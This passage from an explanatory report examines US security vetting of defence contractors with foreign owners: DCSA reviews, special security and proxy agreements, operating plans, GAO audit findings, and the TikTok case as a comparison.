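DCSA would probably begin with the venture fund's partnership agreement and any side letters, to learn who the general partner is, where it manages the fund and whether the limited partners can replace it. DCSA would also ask what the sovereign fund learns about the testing firm. Revenue and profit figures are fairly harmless, but the names of the firm's clients could help a foreign intelligence service choose targets.

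The government would next consider what the two outside investors could do together. They hold 42 per cent of the shares, so the founder can outvote them on ordinary matters. But if the firm's charter required a two-thirds majority to sell the business, the founder would need the support of at least one of them. The fund's veto over a new chief executive also gives it more power than a 30 per cent stake alone would, since the chief executive of a small firm is likely to be the senior official accountable for its classified work.

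The British company is both a shareholder and a client, so officials would ask what its executive can learn from sitting on the firm's board. The firm must submit a separate statement about the executive's foreign affiliations, covering their duties at both companies, the share of their time they give to the British one, and how often they visit it. Officials would also want to know who owns the British company, because a company registered in Britain may have owners from elsewhere.

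If the answers were satisfactory, DCSA could still clear the firm, most likely under a mitigation agreement designed for minority investors with board seats. If the general partner refused to identify its investors, the firm might be unable to complete the form. It could then fail to get a clearance even though nobody had shown that the sovereign fund had improper influence.

### How far the government checks the answers

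The process starts with the company's own answers. Someone with authority to bind the company certifies that they are true, complete and correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief". A witness must watch that person sign, but does not vouch for the answers.

A false or misleading answer can cost the company its clearance, and knowingly making a false statement to the government is a federal crime. These penalties give an honest company a strong reason to be careful, but they do much less to prevent errors by a company that has itself been deceived. If the Cayman fund conceals the sovereign fund's side letter, the founder can sign an inaccurate certificate in good faith.

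Officials can check some answers against the supporting documents. They can compare the company's description of an investor's rights with the shareholder agreement, or its list of owners with its share register. For listed companies, they can also consult the ownership reports that large shareholders file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A private firm's documents mostly come from the firm itself, however, so officials are more likely to catch a careless answer than to discover a secret agreement that the firm left out.

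The rules let DCSA consider any relevant information, not only what the company submits. Its counterintelligence office uses intelligence from all kinds of sources to review companies' beneficial ownership and foreign influence. According to DCSA's *Section 847 Expanding FOCI 2024* (2024), this work helps officials design protective measures and decide whether to deny or revoke clearances. This review is the strongest independent check in the process, because an intelligence agency may know about a connection that appears in no company document. It can still miss a new shell company that no agency has records on.

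In 2023 White & Case counted five stages of review for new applicants, involving the clearance branch, a field office, a regional office and two specialist units at headquarters. GAO reports that DCSA added 76 industrial security posts in the 2025 financial year, 42 of them at headquarters, partly to meet a legal requirement to vet more companies. That requirement also adds work, because a Department of Defense (2024) policy extends beneficial ownership assessments to the larger unclassified contracts covered by the 2019 law.

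Ownership can also change after DCSA finishes its review. Dechert's *Dealmakers on Notice* warns foreign investors that any new shareholding, board appointment or governance arrangement may trigger another review. A cleared company has 30 days to report a significant change, but it can only report changes it knows about. If the sovereign fund sold its interest in the Cayman fund to another government's investment company, the testing firm's own share register would stay the same. Officials might ask about ownership at a later security review, but GAO found that DCSA conducts less than 40 per cent of its required inspections.

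## How do special security agreements and proxy boards keep a foreign owner out?

The limits that DCSA places on a company under FOCI depend on the source of the foreign influence. If it comes from a loan or a large foreign customer, the company might repay the loan, find other customers or move its classified work into a separate unit. If it comes from a foreign shareholder, DCSA and the company usually agree on one of five instruments. The least restrictive barely limits the shareholder's rights, while the two strictest take away nearly all its votes.

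Most of these instruments depend on outsiders joining the board. Outside directors sit beside the owner's representatives, while proxy holders cast the owner's votes. Both must be US citizens who live in the United States and hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's. New appointees must also have no prior involvement with the company, its affiliates or its owner.

| Instrument | When DCSA may accept it | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner may still decide | What the company may receive |
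|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has a minority stake and no right to a board seat | The company's usual directors, with nobody representing the owner | It votes its shares but has no say in classified work | No special limit |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a minority stake and a right to a board seat | The owner's representatives and at least one outside director | It votes its shares and takes part in ordinary business through its directors | No special limit |
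| Special security agreement (SSA) | The owner has a majority stake or effective control | At least three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | It takes part in ordinary business and can block a merger, a major sale or bankruptcy | Proscribed information, the most sensitive classes, only after further review or under an exemption |
| Proxy agreement | The owner has a majority stake or effective control | At least three proxy holders and other directors they choose, normally with nobody representing the owner | It can block a major sale, a merger, certain borrowing, dissolution or bankruptcy | No special limit |
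| Voting trust | The owner has a majority stake or effective control | Three trustees and other directors they choose | The same decisions as under a proxy agreement | No special limit |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* illustrates the two lightest instruments with a Briton who owns 10 per cent of a company and a Danish corporation that owns 25 per cent. But the investor's rights matter more than these percentages. Brower and Capito (2025) point out in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that a minority investor who can veto board decisions may need stricter terms.

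In a board resolution, the directors identify the foreign shareholder and certify that they can keep it away from classified information. They also promise not to give its representatives any post with influence over classified contracts, and they renew the certification every year. Nobody from outside joins the board, so this protection relies on the directors' promises and the shareholder's lack of votes.

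A voting trust differs from a proxy agreement mainly in legal form, because under a voting trust the owner transfers title to the shares as well as the votes. DCSA describes the two as substantially identical. Neither restricts the classified information a company may receive, so the company gains no extra access when its owner gives up title.

DCSA can combine these instruments or accept similar ones. It can also grant a limited clearance to a company that won't accept any of them, but normally only if the owner's country has an industrial security agreement with the United States.

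### A British buyer takes 70 per cent

A British security company owns 12 per cent of the testing firm from the previous section, and a Cayman venture fund owns 30 per cent. Both have board seats. The firm would probably have a security control agreement. Inside directors represent the foreign shareholder, and one published *Security Control Agreement* requires at least as many outside directors. The fund's director is American but represents a foreign investor, so the firm might have two inside directors and need two outside directors.

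Now suppose the British company buys all the fund's shares and another 28 per cent from the founder. It then owns 70 per cent, while the founder keeps 30 per cent and stays on as chief executive. The British company can outvote the founder even on decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so the firm needs an agreement designed for a controlling owner.

When the firm reports the talks to DCSA, it must identify the buyer, describe the type of deal and propose a plan for limiting the buyer's influence. DCSA can leave the clearance in force during good-faith negotiations as long as classified information does not appear to be at risk.

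If the sale closes before the firm has submitted an acceptable plan and agreed to interim measures, a Department of Defense manual requires DCSA to invalidate the clearance until the firm has done both. Both sides so have a strong reason to settle the terms before closing. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, may review the purchase at the same time. If DCSA can't agree on terms with the firm, it can recommend a full investigation by the committee.

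Interim measures can last for years. Leonardo DRS, an American defence contractor, committed itself to an interim version of its proxy agreement with its Italian majority owner, Leonardo, four years before DCSA approved the final text in March 2025. The agreement is included in the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors.

### The board under a special security agreement

An SSA lets a controlling foreign owner keep seats on the board, but not a majority of them. SFA, a Maryland defence contractor, signed a *Special Security Agreement* (2007) with the Defense Department and a chain of owners that ended in Luxembourg. Its parent company appointed the whole board, which had to include:

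- at least three outside directors
- at least one inside director, who represented the parent
- at least one officer director, who was a cleared senior employee of SFA

Under that agreement, the inside directors could not outnumber the other directors combined. The test in *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023) is stricter, because the outside directors alone must outnumber the inside directors.

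The testing firm could meet both requirements with six directors: three outside directors, the founder as officer director, and two British executives. If the British executives proposed something the other four opposed, they would lose four votes to two, even though their company owns 70 per cent of the shares.

Under the SFA terms, neither executive could hold a US clearance as an inside director, even if one were American. The board would pass a resolution excluding them from classified information and could not repeal it without the government's approval. Neither could chair the board.

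The British company would still have considerable power. Its directors could vote on budgets, prices and strategy like anyone else. Under the SFA agreement, a board meeting needs at least one inside director to be valid, so the British executives could hold up ordinary business by staying away. The board would also need the parent's written approval for any of the following:

- selling property or buying assets outside the ordinary course of business
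- merging, reorganising or dissolving the company
- filing for bankruptcy
- starting to end the agreement, in most circumstances

### Choosing and removing outside directors

The British company would nominate the three outside directors, and DCSA would approve or reject them. The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, described what it wanted from nominees in *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018). It had mostly judged them by a questionnaire and a résumé, but planned to examine the skills of the whole board. It worried that a board of security experts might run the business badly and that a board of business executives might neglect security.

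The agency also expected to reject anyone who served on more than three other boards, unless there was good reason for an exception. It planned to require training within 45 days as a condition of approval, and to withdraw approval from directors who could no longer do the job effectively.

The owner could defeat the arrangement if it could dismiss any outside director who voted against it. Under the SFA agreement, the owner must normally give 20 days' notice, get a written statement that the government does not object, and have an approved successor ready. The owner can remove a director immediately to prevent a breach of the law or damage to the company, but it must still notify the government.

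### The government security committee

Under every instrument except a board resolution, the company's board must set up a permanent government security committee. Its members are normally the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, plus the directors who are cleared officers of the company. In the testing firm, the committee would include the three outside directors and the founder but not the two British executives.

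The committee makes sure the company follows the security rules and promptly investigates and reports violations. The facility security officer advises the committee and attends its meetings. Management selects the officer, but the committee's chair must approve the appointment and any replacement. This makes it harder for a chief executive who wants to please the owner to replace a strict security officer with a more lenient one.

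### The board under a proxy agreement

A proxy agreement would take the British company off the testing firm's board. The company would keep its shares and receive any dividends, but three proxy holders would cast nearly all its votes. All three would be directors and could choose the other directors, so the board might consist of those three and the founder.

DCSA's standard *Proxy Agreement* lets the owner nominate the first proxy holders, subject to DCSA's approval, but bars it from suggesting their successors. When a proxy holder leaves, the others nominate a successor, and the owner has 20 days to veto the nominee without giving a reason. If the owner vetoes three nominees in a row, the third nominee can still take the post with DCSA's approval, unless the owner appeals for reasonable cause.

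The owner can dismiss a proxy holder without DCSA's permission only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It needs permission to remove one for breaking the agreement, which includes failing to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests.

The owner keeps a veto over changes that could destroy or transform its investment, such as a merger or the sale of much of the business, but it loses the power to run the company. Suppose the British company wanted to replace the testing firm's chief executive. Under the SSA, the owner's two directors could argue for this at a board meeting and would win if two outside directors agreed. Under a proxy agreement, the owner could suggest it to the proxy holders, who could ignore the suggestion.

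A large company may be able to negotiate better terms. Leonardo owns about 72 per cent of Leonardo DRS, and the Italian government owns about 30 per cent of Leonardo. The Leonardo DRS agreement requires at least five proxy holders, but Leonardo's American holding company appoints their successors. The holding company also proposes candidates for up to three other board seats, and the proxy holders choose among them. DCSA must approve any candidate whose ties to Leonardo would prevent them from counting as independent.

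Leonardo DRS also needs Leonardo's approval for any purchase or sale outside the ordinary course of business that is worth more than 2 per cent of the previous year's revenue. Leonardo can receive budgets, quarterly results and management performance reviews, and can ask to meet the proxy holders once a year. The proxy holders who signed the agreement include George Casey, a former Army chief of staff, and Frances Townsend, who advised President George W. Bush on homeland security. A testing firm with forty employees would probably have to accept terms closer to DCSA's standard text.

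### Controls on daily work

The company also has to write operating plans, because a balanced board can't stop an administrator in London from reading the testing firm's email. DCSA does not treat a mitigation agreement as final until it has approved the required plans.

The **technology control plan** stops non-US citizens from accessing information they are not allowed to see. It covers visitors and the company's own staff, and may require special badges, escorts or separate work areas. If the testing firm hired a British tester who had never worked for the owner, the plan would still apply.

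The **electronic communications plan** separates the company's networks from its owner's. It includes a diagram showing which networks the two share and which the owner can't enter, and covers firewalls, email servers and remote administration. According to Kitzman, it also provides a way to monitor communications between the two companies. The Leonardo DRS plan must also cover phone and video calls, and must guard against both leaks and attempts to influence classified work.

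**Visit approvals** control in-person meetings. At Leonardo DRS, anyone representing the owner's group needs advance approval from a designated proxy holder for each visit, and must explain its exact purpose. The rule also covers visits by the company's staff to the owner and meetings held elsewhere. Purely social meetings need no permission, but participants must report them afterwards. Under an SSA, the security committee decides how much notice the owner must give for routine business visits, a category that proxy agreements don't have.

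The **affiliated operations plan** limits the services that the company and its owner can share. The Leonardo DRS agreement sets different rules for different arrangements:

- **Shared employees:** DCSA must approve the plan before anyone works for both sides.
- **A shared outside supplier, such as an accountant:** A majority of the security committee can approve it, but DCSA can require the committee to reverse the decision.
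- **Ordinary contracts between the two companies:** A majority of the security committee must approve them in advance.
- **Other shared services or products:** DCSA must approve the plan first.

These limits would affect the testing firm immediately, since the British company is one of its clients and provides 8 per cent of its revenue. Under the Leonardo DRS terms, the security committee would have to approve each new contract between the two companies. The British company would need DCSA's approval to run the firm's payroll from London. Under a proxy agreement, the firm would also have to be able to survive as an independent business.

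The **facilities location plan** covers shared premises. A cleared company generally can't have the same address as its foreign parent or affiliates, and DCSA examines offices that are close together. The British company therefore could not simply move its American sales team into the testing firm's spare rooms.

The operating plans may matter more to an AI developer than who sits on the board. If the London owner's administrators managed the testing firm's laptops, they might be able to read whatever an AI model produced without asking any director.

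### The annual report and meeting

Every year, starting one year after the agreement takes effect, the chair of the security committee must send DCSA a compliance report. The report describes how the company has carried out the agreement, every known breach and the company's response, and any changes in ownership, senior staff and security procedures.

The Leonardo DRS report must also list any transfers of classified or export-controlled information to the owner's group, with the legal authority for each. It must confirm that someone has reviewed the records of visits and communications between the company and the group, and it must name foreign creditors and significant foreign sources of income.

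DCSA meets with the security committee at least once a year to discuss compliance, practical problems and whether the controls need to change. At Leonardo DRS, the owner also attends this meeting, where it can complain about a restriction openly instead of pressuring the directors in private.

The reports come mainly from the people whose work they describe, so they may miss a breach that nobody at the company noticed. For a serious breach, the Leonardo DRS agreement lets the government transfer classified contracts to another company at Leonardo DRS's expense, end the contracts, revoke the clearance or ban Leonardo DRS from all federal contracts. Most of these penalties hurt the American company directly and hurt the foreign owner by lowering the value of its shares in that company.

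### Access to proscribed information

An owner that chooses an SSA keeps more control than under a proxy agreement, but the company may find it harder to win the most sensitive work. Proscribed information has five classes:

- Top Secret information
- information in special access programmes, which have stricter controls than ordinary classified work
- sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence
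- communications security material, such as the keys and equipment that protect government messages
- Restricted Data, which mainly concerns nuclear weapons

Before a company under an SSA may see any of this, DCSA normally has to make a National Interest Determination (NID), a finding that the company's access is consistent with national security. An NID can cover a single contract or a whole programme.

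For three of the classes, another agency must also agree: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence information, the National Security Agency for communications security material, and the Department of Energy for Restricted Data. If one agency refuses, the company may still receive the other classes.

Each agency has 30 days to answer DCSA's request, but the government-wide rule on eCFR lets it use that time to ask for more information and agree on a timetable. The agency must then give an update every 30 days until it decides, so there is no final deadline.

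The Information Security Oversight Office proposed changes to the rule in January 2017 and received seven sets of comments from companies, industry groups and law firms. The vast majority of the comments concerned national interest determinations, and the commenters strongly recommended abolishing them or, failing that, simplifying the process for making them.

The determination can put a foreign-owned company at a commercial disadvantage. The company could satisfy DCSA about its owner, win a contract and then wait while as many as three other agencies considered its access. An American-owned competitor would not face that delay, so a government customer in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the competitor. The determination also partly repeats DCSA's earlier work, because DCSA already considered the owner and the sensitivity of the information when it negotiated the SSA.

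A second check can still be justified because an SSA leaves the foreign owner's representatives on the board, and the agencies responsible for intelligence or nuclear secrets may understand the harm from a leak better than DCSA does. Under the current rule, the determinations remain, but those agencies should not duplicate earlier work. A company generally doesn't need their agreement again to renew a contract on the same terms.

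Congress removed the requirement for some allied owners through section 842 of the defence authorisation act for the 2019 financial year, which the operating manual on eCFR names as an exception. Since October 2020, section 842 has exempted an American subsidiary under an SSA if all its parent companies are in countries that belong to the "national technology and industrial base". When Congress passed the exemption, those countries were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. Congress added New Zealand in 2022.

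The testing firm would therefore need no NID if its British parent and every company above that parent were in those countries. It would still need the SSA and a clearance at the right level. A Luxembourg holding company anywhere in the chain would end the exemption, even if British citizens owned it.

This makes the choice fairly easy for the British buyer. A proxy agreement would take away most of its control and might bring the firm little or no extra access, so the buyer would probably prefer an SSA if DCSA agreed. A French buyer that wanted Top Secret contracts would have a harder decision, because it would have to either go through the NID process or give up its seats.

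### Whom do the directors serve?

Directors ordinarily owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Outside directors and proxy holders do too, but the government also relies on them to protect its information. In its *Guidelines for Trustees PHs ODs* (2009), the Defense Security Service told candidates that it expected them to represent US national security interests. In 2018 the agency acknowledged that members of these boards must "serve multiple masters".

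The agreements deal with this conflict by ranking the duties. Under the SFA agreement, outside directors were to act in the company's best interests, consistent with US national security concerns. DCSA's standard proxy agreement states more explicitly that proxy holders must put the US national interest first, and act in the interests of the company and its shareholders where these are compatible with it. Brower and Capito describe the same order of duties for outside directors.

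This order is clear when the owner asks for classified information, but it is less helpful with ordinary business decisions. Suppose the British company wants to close the testing firm's classified team because commercial work is more profitable. An outside director might oppose the closure because a government project would lose skilled testers. The owner might reply that other contractors could easily do the work and that the director is protecting the firm's staff at the shareholders' expense.

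Brower and Capito, who practise law in this field, think owners should argue that outside directors must not automatically treat the subsidiary's interests as those of national security, because cutting staff or closing a production line may do the country no harm. This seems right, since otherwise a director could use national security to defend almost any poor business decision. But if the dispute reaches DCSA, the owner is appealing to an agency whose main job is to protect classified information.

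The two lawyers say owners have other complaints. Owners may be unable to correct poor performance at a company they own, and they may lose the savings from shared technology, staff and computer systems that made the purchase attractive. A director who resents being removed may also tell the government that the owner is trying to gain improper control, and even a false accusation can damage the owner's relationship with DCSA.

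The restrictions exist because an owner can use the same powers for good or bad reasons. If a parent could freely dismiss directors, it could fire one for refusing to share secrets and blame poor results. A shared computer system that saves money could also give the parent access to files. DCSA often can't tell an owner's motives in advance, so it limits the powers themselves, even for honest owners.

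Owners can reduce the burden by putting classified work in a separate subsidiary and leaving their other American businesses outside the agreement. Brower and Capito warn that this may work only if the subsidiary can largely support itself. If only six of the testing firm's forty employees did classified work, a subsidiary of those six might struggle to pay for its own managers, offices and computer systems.

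The company pays the outside directors and proxy holders, which creates another possible conflict. Under DCSA's standard proxy agreement, the owner and the proxy holders negotiate the pay in advance, and it stays fixed for as long as they serve. The owner therefore can't cut a proxy holder's pay to punish them or raise it to reward them.

Even independent directors may not know enough about what happens at the company. The standard agreement requires proxy holders to meet at least four times a year, but each of them has to attend only half of the official meetings. Between meetings, they depend heavily on the facility security officer, an employee of the company they oversee, to tell them what the owner is doing.

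## How well has this vetting worked?

Nobody has measured how many secrets this vetting protects. Audits show that the government has become better at spotting foreign owners since 2005 but does not do most of the security reviews it is supposed to. Dishonest employees or hackers committed some of the best-known thefts from contractors, and ownership checks are not designed to stop them.

### The 2005 audit of foreign-owned contractors

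In 2004 GAO concluded that the Defense Department could not give adequate assurance that its oversight protected classified information. A year later GAO examined contractors under foreign influence. It reviewed 27 case files on contractors with various foreign business dealings and interviewed headquarters officials, field staff and some of the contractors. This sample could reveal problems but was too small to show how common they were.

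GAO found several contractors that had reported foreign ties very late or not at all:

- One contractor reported a subcontract with a foreign company 21 months after awarding it.
- Another hired a foreign national as its president and didn't tell the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor. The agency's local representative found out nine months later from the company's website.
- A foreign national sat on a third contractor's board for 15 months before the agency knew, and it learned of this only because the auditors noticed.

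Two other contractors appeared to have kept working without a protective agreement after foreign companies bought them, one for two months and the other for at least six. Officials at the second company said they had reported the sale. The rules at the time required the agency to suspend a clearance in these circumstances, but officials at both companies said it had not suspended theirs. Some field offices told the auditors that they would suspend a clearance as soon as they learned of the problem. Others said they rarely did so if the company was negotiating in good faith, which the current rules allow.

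The agency also didn't know how many contractors had mitigation agreements. Headquarters kept central records of voting trusts, proxy agreements and SSAs, but records of lighter arrangements were in paper files at field offices. Representatives had to trace owners through loan agreements and stock filings, but they weren't required to have any legal or financial training, and some had never handled a case of foreign influence.

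The Defense Department rejected seven of the eight recommendations and partly accepted the other. It argued that how long an agreement takes to put in place is not directly related to whether secrets leak. It also said that fewer than 3 per cent of about 12,000 cleared companies had such an agreement, so analysing their results had little value. GAO replied that it was unclear how the department had arrived at that percentage, since the agency didn't collect the figures.

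The department was right that a delay does not in itself mean a leak, but it could not find out whether longer delays lead to more leaks without the dates it was refusing to collect.

It eventually carried out six of the eight recommendations. According to GAO's record of what followed, the agency clarified when and how contractors should report foreign transactions, surveyed its staff's training needs and built a database to track pending cases. It never carried out two:

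- collecting the dates on which foreign transactions occurred and protective measures began
- combining the results of annual meetings, compliance reports and counterintelligence work

These two would have done the most to show whether the agreements work.

### Better detection, but too few reviews

The next major audit, GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018), found that the agency had improved. The auditors chose 13 facilities with mitigation agreements, at least two from each of the agency's four regions, and visited all four regional offices. They warned that the sample did not represent all cleared facilities.

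In 2008 the agency had set up a headquarters division to analyse foreign influence, with specialists in business, intelligence and international law. Seven of the 13 case files contained a summary of the specialists' analysis. Headquarters also sent field staff a weekly bulletin about business deals that might affect cleared companies. This addressed one of the problems from 2005, because a representative could now learn about a takeover even if the contractor had not reported it.

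The agency was much less successful at visiting contractors. It told Congress that it had been unable to review about 60 per cent of cleared facilities in the 2016 financial year, according to GAO. At about the same time, the Defense Security Service's *An Agency in Transition* warned that adversaries were attacking cleared companies at an unprecedented rate and stealing national security information. The agency had a reason to stress the danger because it was making the case for a new way of working, but agencies don't often volunteer that adversaries are stealing information from the companies they supervise.

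The audit recommended only that the agency decide how to work with contractors and other government bodies under its new approach. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, citing a July 2020 communication strategy and a new national centre for lower-risk facilities. Some of the strongest criticism in the next audit was of that centre.

### What DCSA's own staff said in 2025

For its 2026 report, GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 DCSA field staff, about a quarter of the regional workforce. It randomly selected inspectors and cybersecurity specialists from both more and less experienced staff, and invited all the managers. Participants in every group said that more staff would reduce risk. Most employees of a busy agency would probably say the same, so the participants' accounts of what they find at companies are more useful evidence.

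Participants in eight groups said that in-person visits to facilities were critical, and one said that visits uncover 90 per cent of non-compliance. In six groups, staff said many companies' insider threat programmes were ineffective. One had asked a five-person company about its programme and was told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it." Staff in six groups also complained about poor self-inspections, and some suspected companies of filling in the paperwork without doing the checks.

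All 12 groups criticised the national centre, which oversees many of the "access elsewhere" facilities. They said it had too few staff, answered contractors slowly and did little to reduce risk. One participant said every facility they had seen from the centre's list was "a mess". Field staff may see mainly the centre's worst cases, but its leaders agreed that it was understaffed and found it hard to measure results. The centre did about 100 remote reviews in the 2025 financial year. This part of the programme, which is the most similar to supervising AI customers, seems to be one of the weakest.

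DCSA still misses most of its required reviews. In the 2023 financial year, it completed 3,618 of the 9,611 facility reviews due, or 38 per cent. It completed 4,634 in 2025, which would be 48 per cent if the same number had been due.

The missed reviews matter because problems build up. DCSA officials told GAO that for each year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. Some field staff saw this after the pandemic, during which DCSA had stopped most visits and completed only 49 reviews in a year. One said that when they returned, they found companies had left many tasks undone, including software updates. This is some of the best evidence that inspections make a difference, though it concerns compliance with the rules, not leaks. DCSA also chooses which reviews to postpone, so the companies it visits late may differ in other ways from those it visits on time.

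GAO lists all four recommendations from 2026 as open, although the Defense Department accepted them and sent plans in August. The department has merged two industrial security offices, moved some staff into security roles and obtained an independent analysis of the national centre's processes. By December 2026, it plans to identify analytic tools for field staff, document the requirements for any new ones, and complete the remaining work on the centre. Its plan to address the staff shortage is not due until September 2027.

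### The latest compliance results

The 2026 audit contains these results for the 2025 financial year:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Security reviews completed | 4,634 |
| Security violations open at some point in the year | 815 |
| Violations closed by September 2025 | 576, after an average of about 67 days |
| Violations still open | 239, for an average of about 101 days so far |
| Vulnerabilities still open in September 2025 | 1,032, of which 78 per cent had been open for 90 days or less |

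A violation is breaking the rules in a way that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to get at that information. Nearly 60 per cent of the violations were "data spills", according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. In a data spill, classified information ends up on an unclassified computer system, for instance because an employee attaches the wrong file to an email.

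The five largest groups of vulnerabilities made up 82 per cent of the total. They involved written procedures, training, decisions about who may see classified information, reporting, and computer security. Foreign ownership is not one of the five, but only a small share of facilities have a mitigation agreement, so its absence is weak evidence of how well these agreements work.

Contractors reported most of the violations themselves. A low number of violations could therefore mean that companies are careful, that they don't notice their mistakes, or that they prefer not to report them. A rise would be just as hard to interpret, since DCSA would probably find more problems if it did more reviews.

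The published ratings don't help much either, because DCSA's 99 per cent figure for general conformity doesn't show how many companies do more than the minimum. GAO doesn't say how often DCSA invalidates or revokes clearances, so an outsider can't tell whether the threat of losing one is real. DCSA (2025) reported vetting about 1,200 entities for signs of foreign influence in the 2024 financial year, but that figure doesn't show how many hidden owners it found.

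### Owners, employees and hackers

A company can lose secrets through its owner, its employees or its computer network. Documented failures of each kind show how much difference ownership vetting could have made.

The ownership process clearly failed in the case of the contractor that worked for at least six months under a new foreign owner. GAO did not report that the owner obtained any secrets, so the only documented harm is the period of exposure. Ownership vetting could have prevented it, because the company said it had reported the sale, and the agency could have suspended the clearance or insisted on temporary protections. The current rule on sales that close too early is aimed at this kind of gap.

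Harold Martin, a contractor with a security clearance, worked at government agencies for at least seven companies, most recently Booz Allen Hamilton, an American firm. According to the Justice Department, he took classified material home from the late 1990s until his arrest in 2016. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving it to anyone. Even a perfect check of his employers' shareholders would not have stopped him, because he already had clearance and access, but closer monitoring of what he copied and carried out might have.

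Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two people in China to break into the networks of American defence contractors, including Boeing. The Justice Department said the conspiracy ran from 2008 to 2014 and sought sensitive military information, including data on the C-17 transport plane. Su told the hackers whom to target and which files to take. A mitigation agreement would not have applied to Boeing, because it is an American company. A more detailed ownership form could not have helped either, though better network security could have.

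These cases don't show how common each kind of failure is. Hackers and dishonest employees commit recognisable crimes that can end in a public trial. A foreign owner who learns something in a board meeting may leave no evidence, and if the government does find out, it may prefer to handle the matter privately.

The electronic communications plan in a mitigation agreement might also make some intrusions harder. In 2005, however, officials told GAO that some protective measures did not include monitoring email or other internet traffic, even though the agency had reported that foreign attempts to gather information online were increasing.

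### TikTok: an agreement that officials rejected

The case of the video app TikTok tests the same ideas outside classified work. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, spent much of 2021 and 2022 negotiating with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which worried that China's government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw.

ByteDance proposed a new subsidiary, TikTok US Data Security, whose directors would need the US government's approval. The American technology company Oracle would store American users' data and inspect the app's software. The government could have the app suspended if ByteDance broke certain terms. The plan resembled a proxy agreement in its approved directors, separate data and limits on contact with the owner.

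Officials decided that ByteDance's proposed safeguards were not enough. The federal appeals court in Washington described their reasons in its 2024 decision in *TikTok v. Garland*. Officials believed that some data on American users would still go to China and that ByteDance would keep some influence over the American business. They also doubted that they could detect violations in software that the government said contained about two billion lines of code, and they did not trust ByteDance to comply without close supervision.

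Officials already had reason to distrust ByteDance, which admitted in December 2022 that employees had improperly obtained data on American journalists while trying to find out who was leaking to them. The incident is better evidence of a foreign owner misusing its access than anything in the 2005 audit, although the data was not classified.

TikTok made a serious case in reply that its proposal dealt with the risks and that the government had stopped negotiating without properly explaining what was wrong with it. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to manipulate content in the United States. Officials were acting on what the owner could do in the future, as they do under the FOCI rules.

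In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of the American TikTok app or have it barred from American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement while the companies negotiated. A deal that closed on 22 January 2026 put the app in a joint venture with a mostly American board. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent at which the law would treat the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary.

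The sale left some ties to ByteDance in place. The joint venture is responsible for protecting American users' data and retraining the system that recommends videos, while ByteDance's side of the business kept advertising and online shopping. MGX is also a foreign investor, but the law covers only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The TikTok case suggests that approved directors are a weaker protection when a company depends on its owner's technology. An American defence contractor under a proxy agreement can often design its own products and run its own computers. TikTok used software that ByteDance's engineers wrote and kept changing, so its directors could have voted independently and still not known what the latest update did. But the outcome doesn't prove that the proposed agreement would have failed, because nobody tried it in full with government supervision. Politics also played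 a large part in the outcome, and Congress might have demanded a sale even if officials had liked the agreement.

### Does the lack of scandals show that the agreements work?

Defenders of the clearance system can point out that few publicly known failures involve companies with mitigation agreements. Martin's and Su's crimes had nothing to do with a contractor's foreign owner. A foreign owner also has a lot at stake, since a serious breach could end all its American subsidiary's government work. In 2005 the Defense Department said the process was adequate to protect classified information, although GAO said the department offered no evidence for this.

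One weakness in the argument is that few companies have these agreements. According to GAO, about 630 of more than 12,000 cleared facilities had one in June 2017, or roughly 5 per cent. If these facilities were exactly as likely as any other to suffer a public failure, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that none of 20 such failures involved one of them. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only with about 60 failures. A handful of famous cases is therefore weak evidence that the agreements make companies safer.

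There is also no proper comparison group, because the government doesn't let foreign-owned contractors handle secrets without protections. Comparing foreign-owned companies that have mitigation agreements to American-owned companies wouldn't show whether the agreements work, because the groups differ in both ownership and oversight. Companies with agreements are normally reviewed every year, while many American-owned companies go longer between reviews. If the foreign-owned companies had fewer leaks, the cause might be the outside directors, the extra inspections or greater caution because they know DCSA is watching.

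Records of known violations also omit undetected leaks, and spies try to avoid detection. The problem is especially hard to fix with foreign owners, who have legitimate reasons to talk to the company. An owner's executive who asks about a contract's profits might also be trying to learn what the contract is for.

Companies that never apply don't appear in the results either, because DCSA has no record of their decision. A firm with a hostile owner might stay away because it expects DCSA to find out, which would be a success for the system. But the paperwork might also deter an honest firm with a complicated but harmless group of investors, and the government would lose a useful contractor.

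For the same reason, a low refusal rate is hard to interpret. At the March 2026 advisory committee meeting, Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the office that hears disputes over contractors' personal clearances, said that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The Information Security Oversight Office's minutes don't include an explanation. It may be that unsuitable people seldom apply or that investigators miss them.

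DCSA could produce better evidence without running an experiment. It could publish how many violations occur at facilities with each type of agreement, how long companies operate before an agreement takes effect, and how often it invalidates or revokes a clearance. It could also inspect a random sample of facilities each year, in addition to those it considers risky, to estimate how many problems its ordinary schedule misses. These data would show whether companies with outside directors follow the rules better than similar companies with lighter controls, though they would not reveal a perfectly hidden leak.

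## What does this vetting cost, and can it be scaled up?

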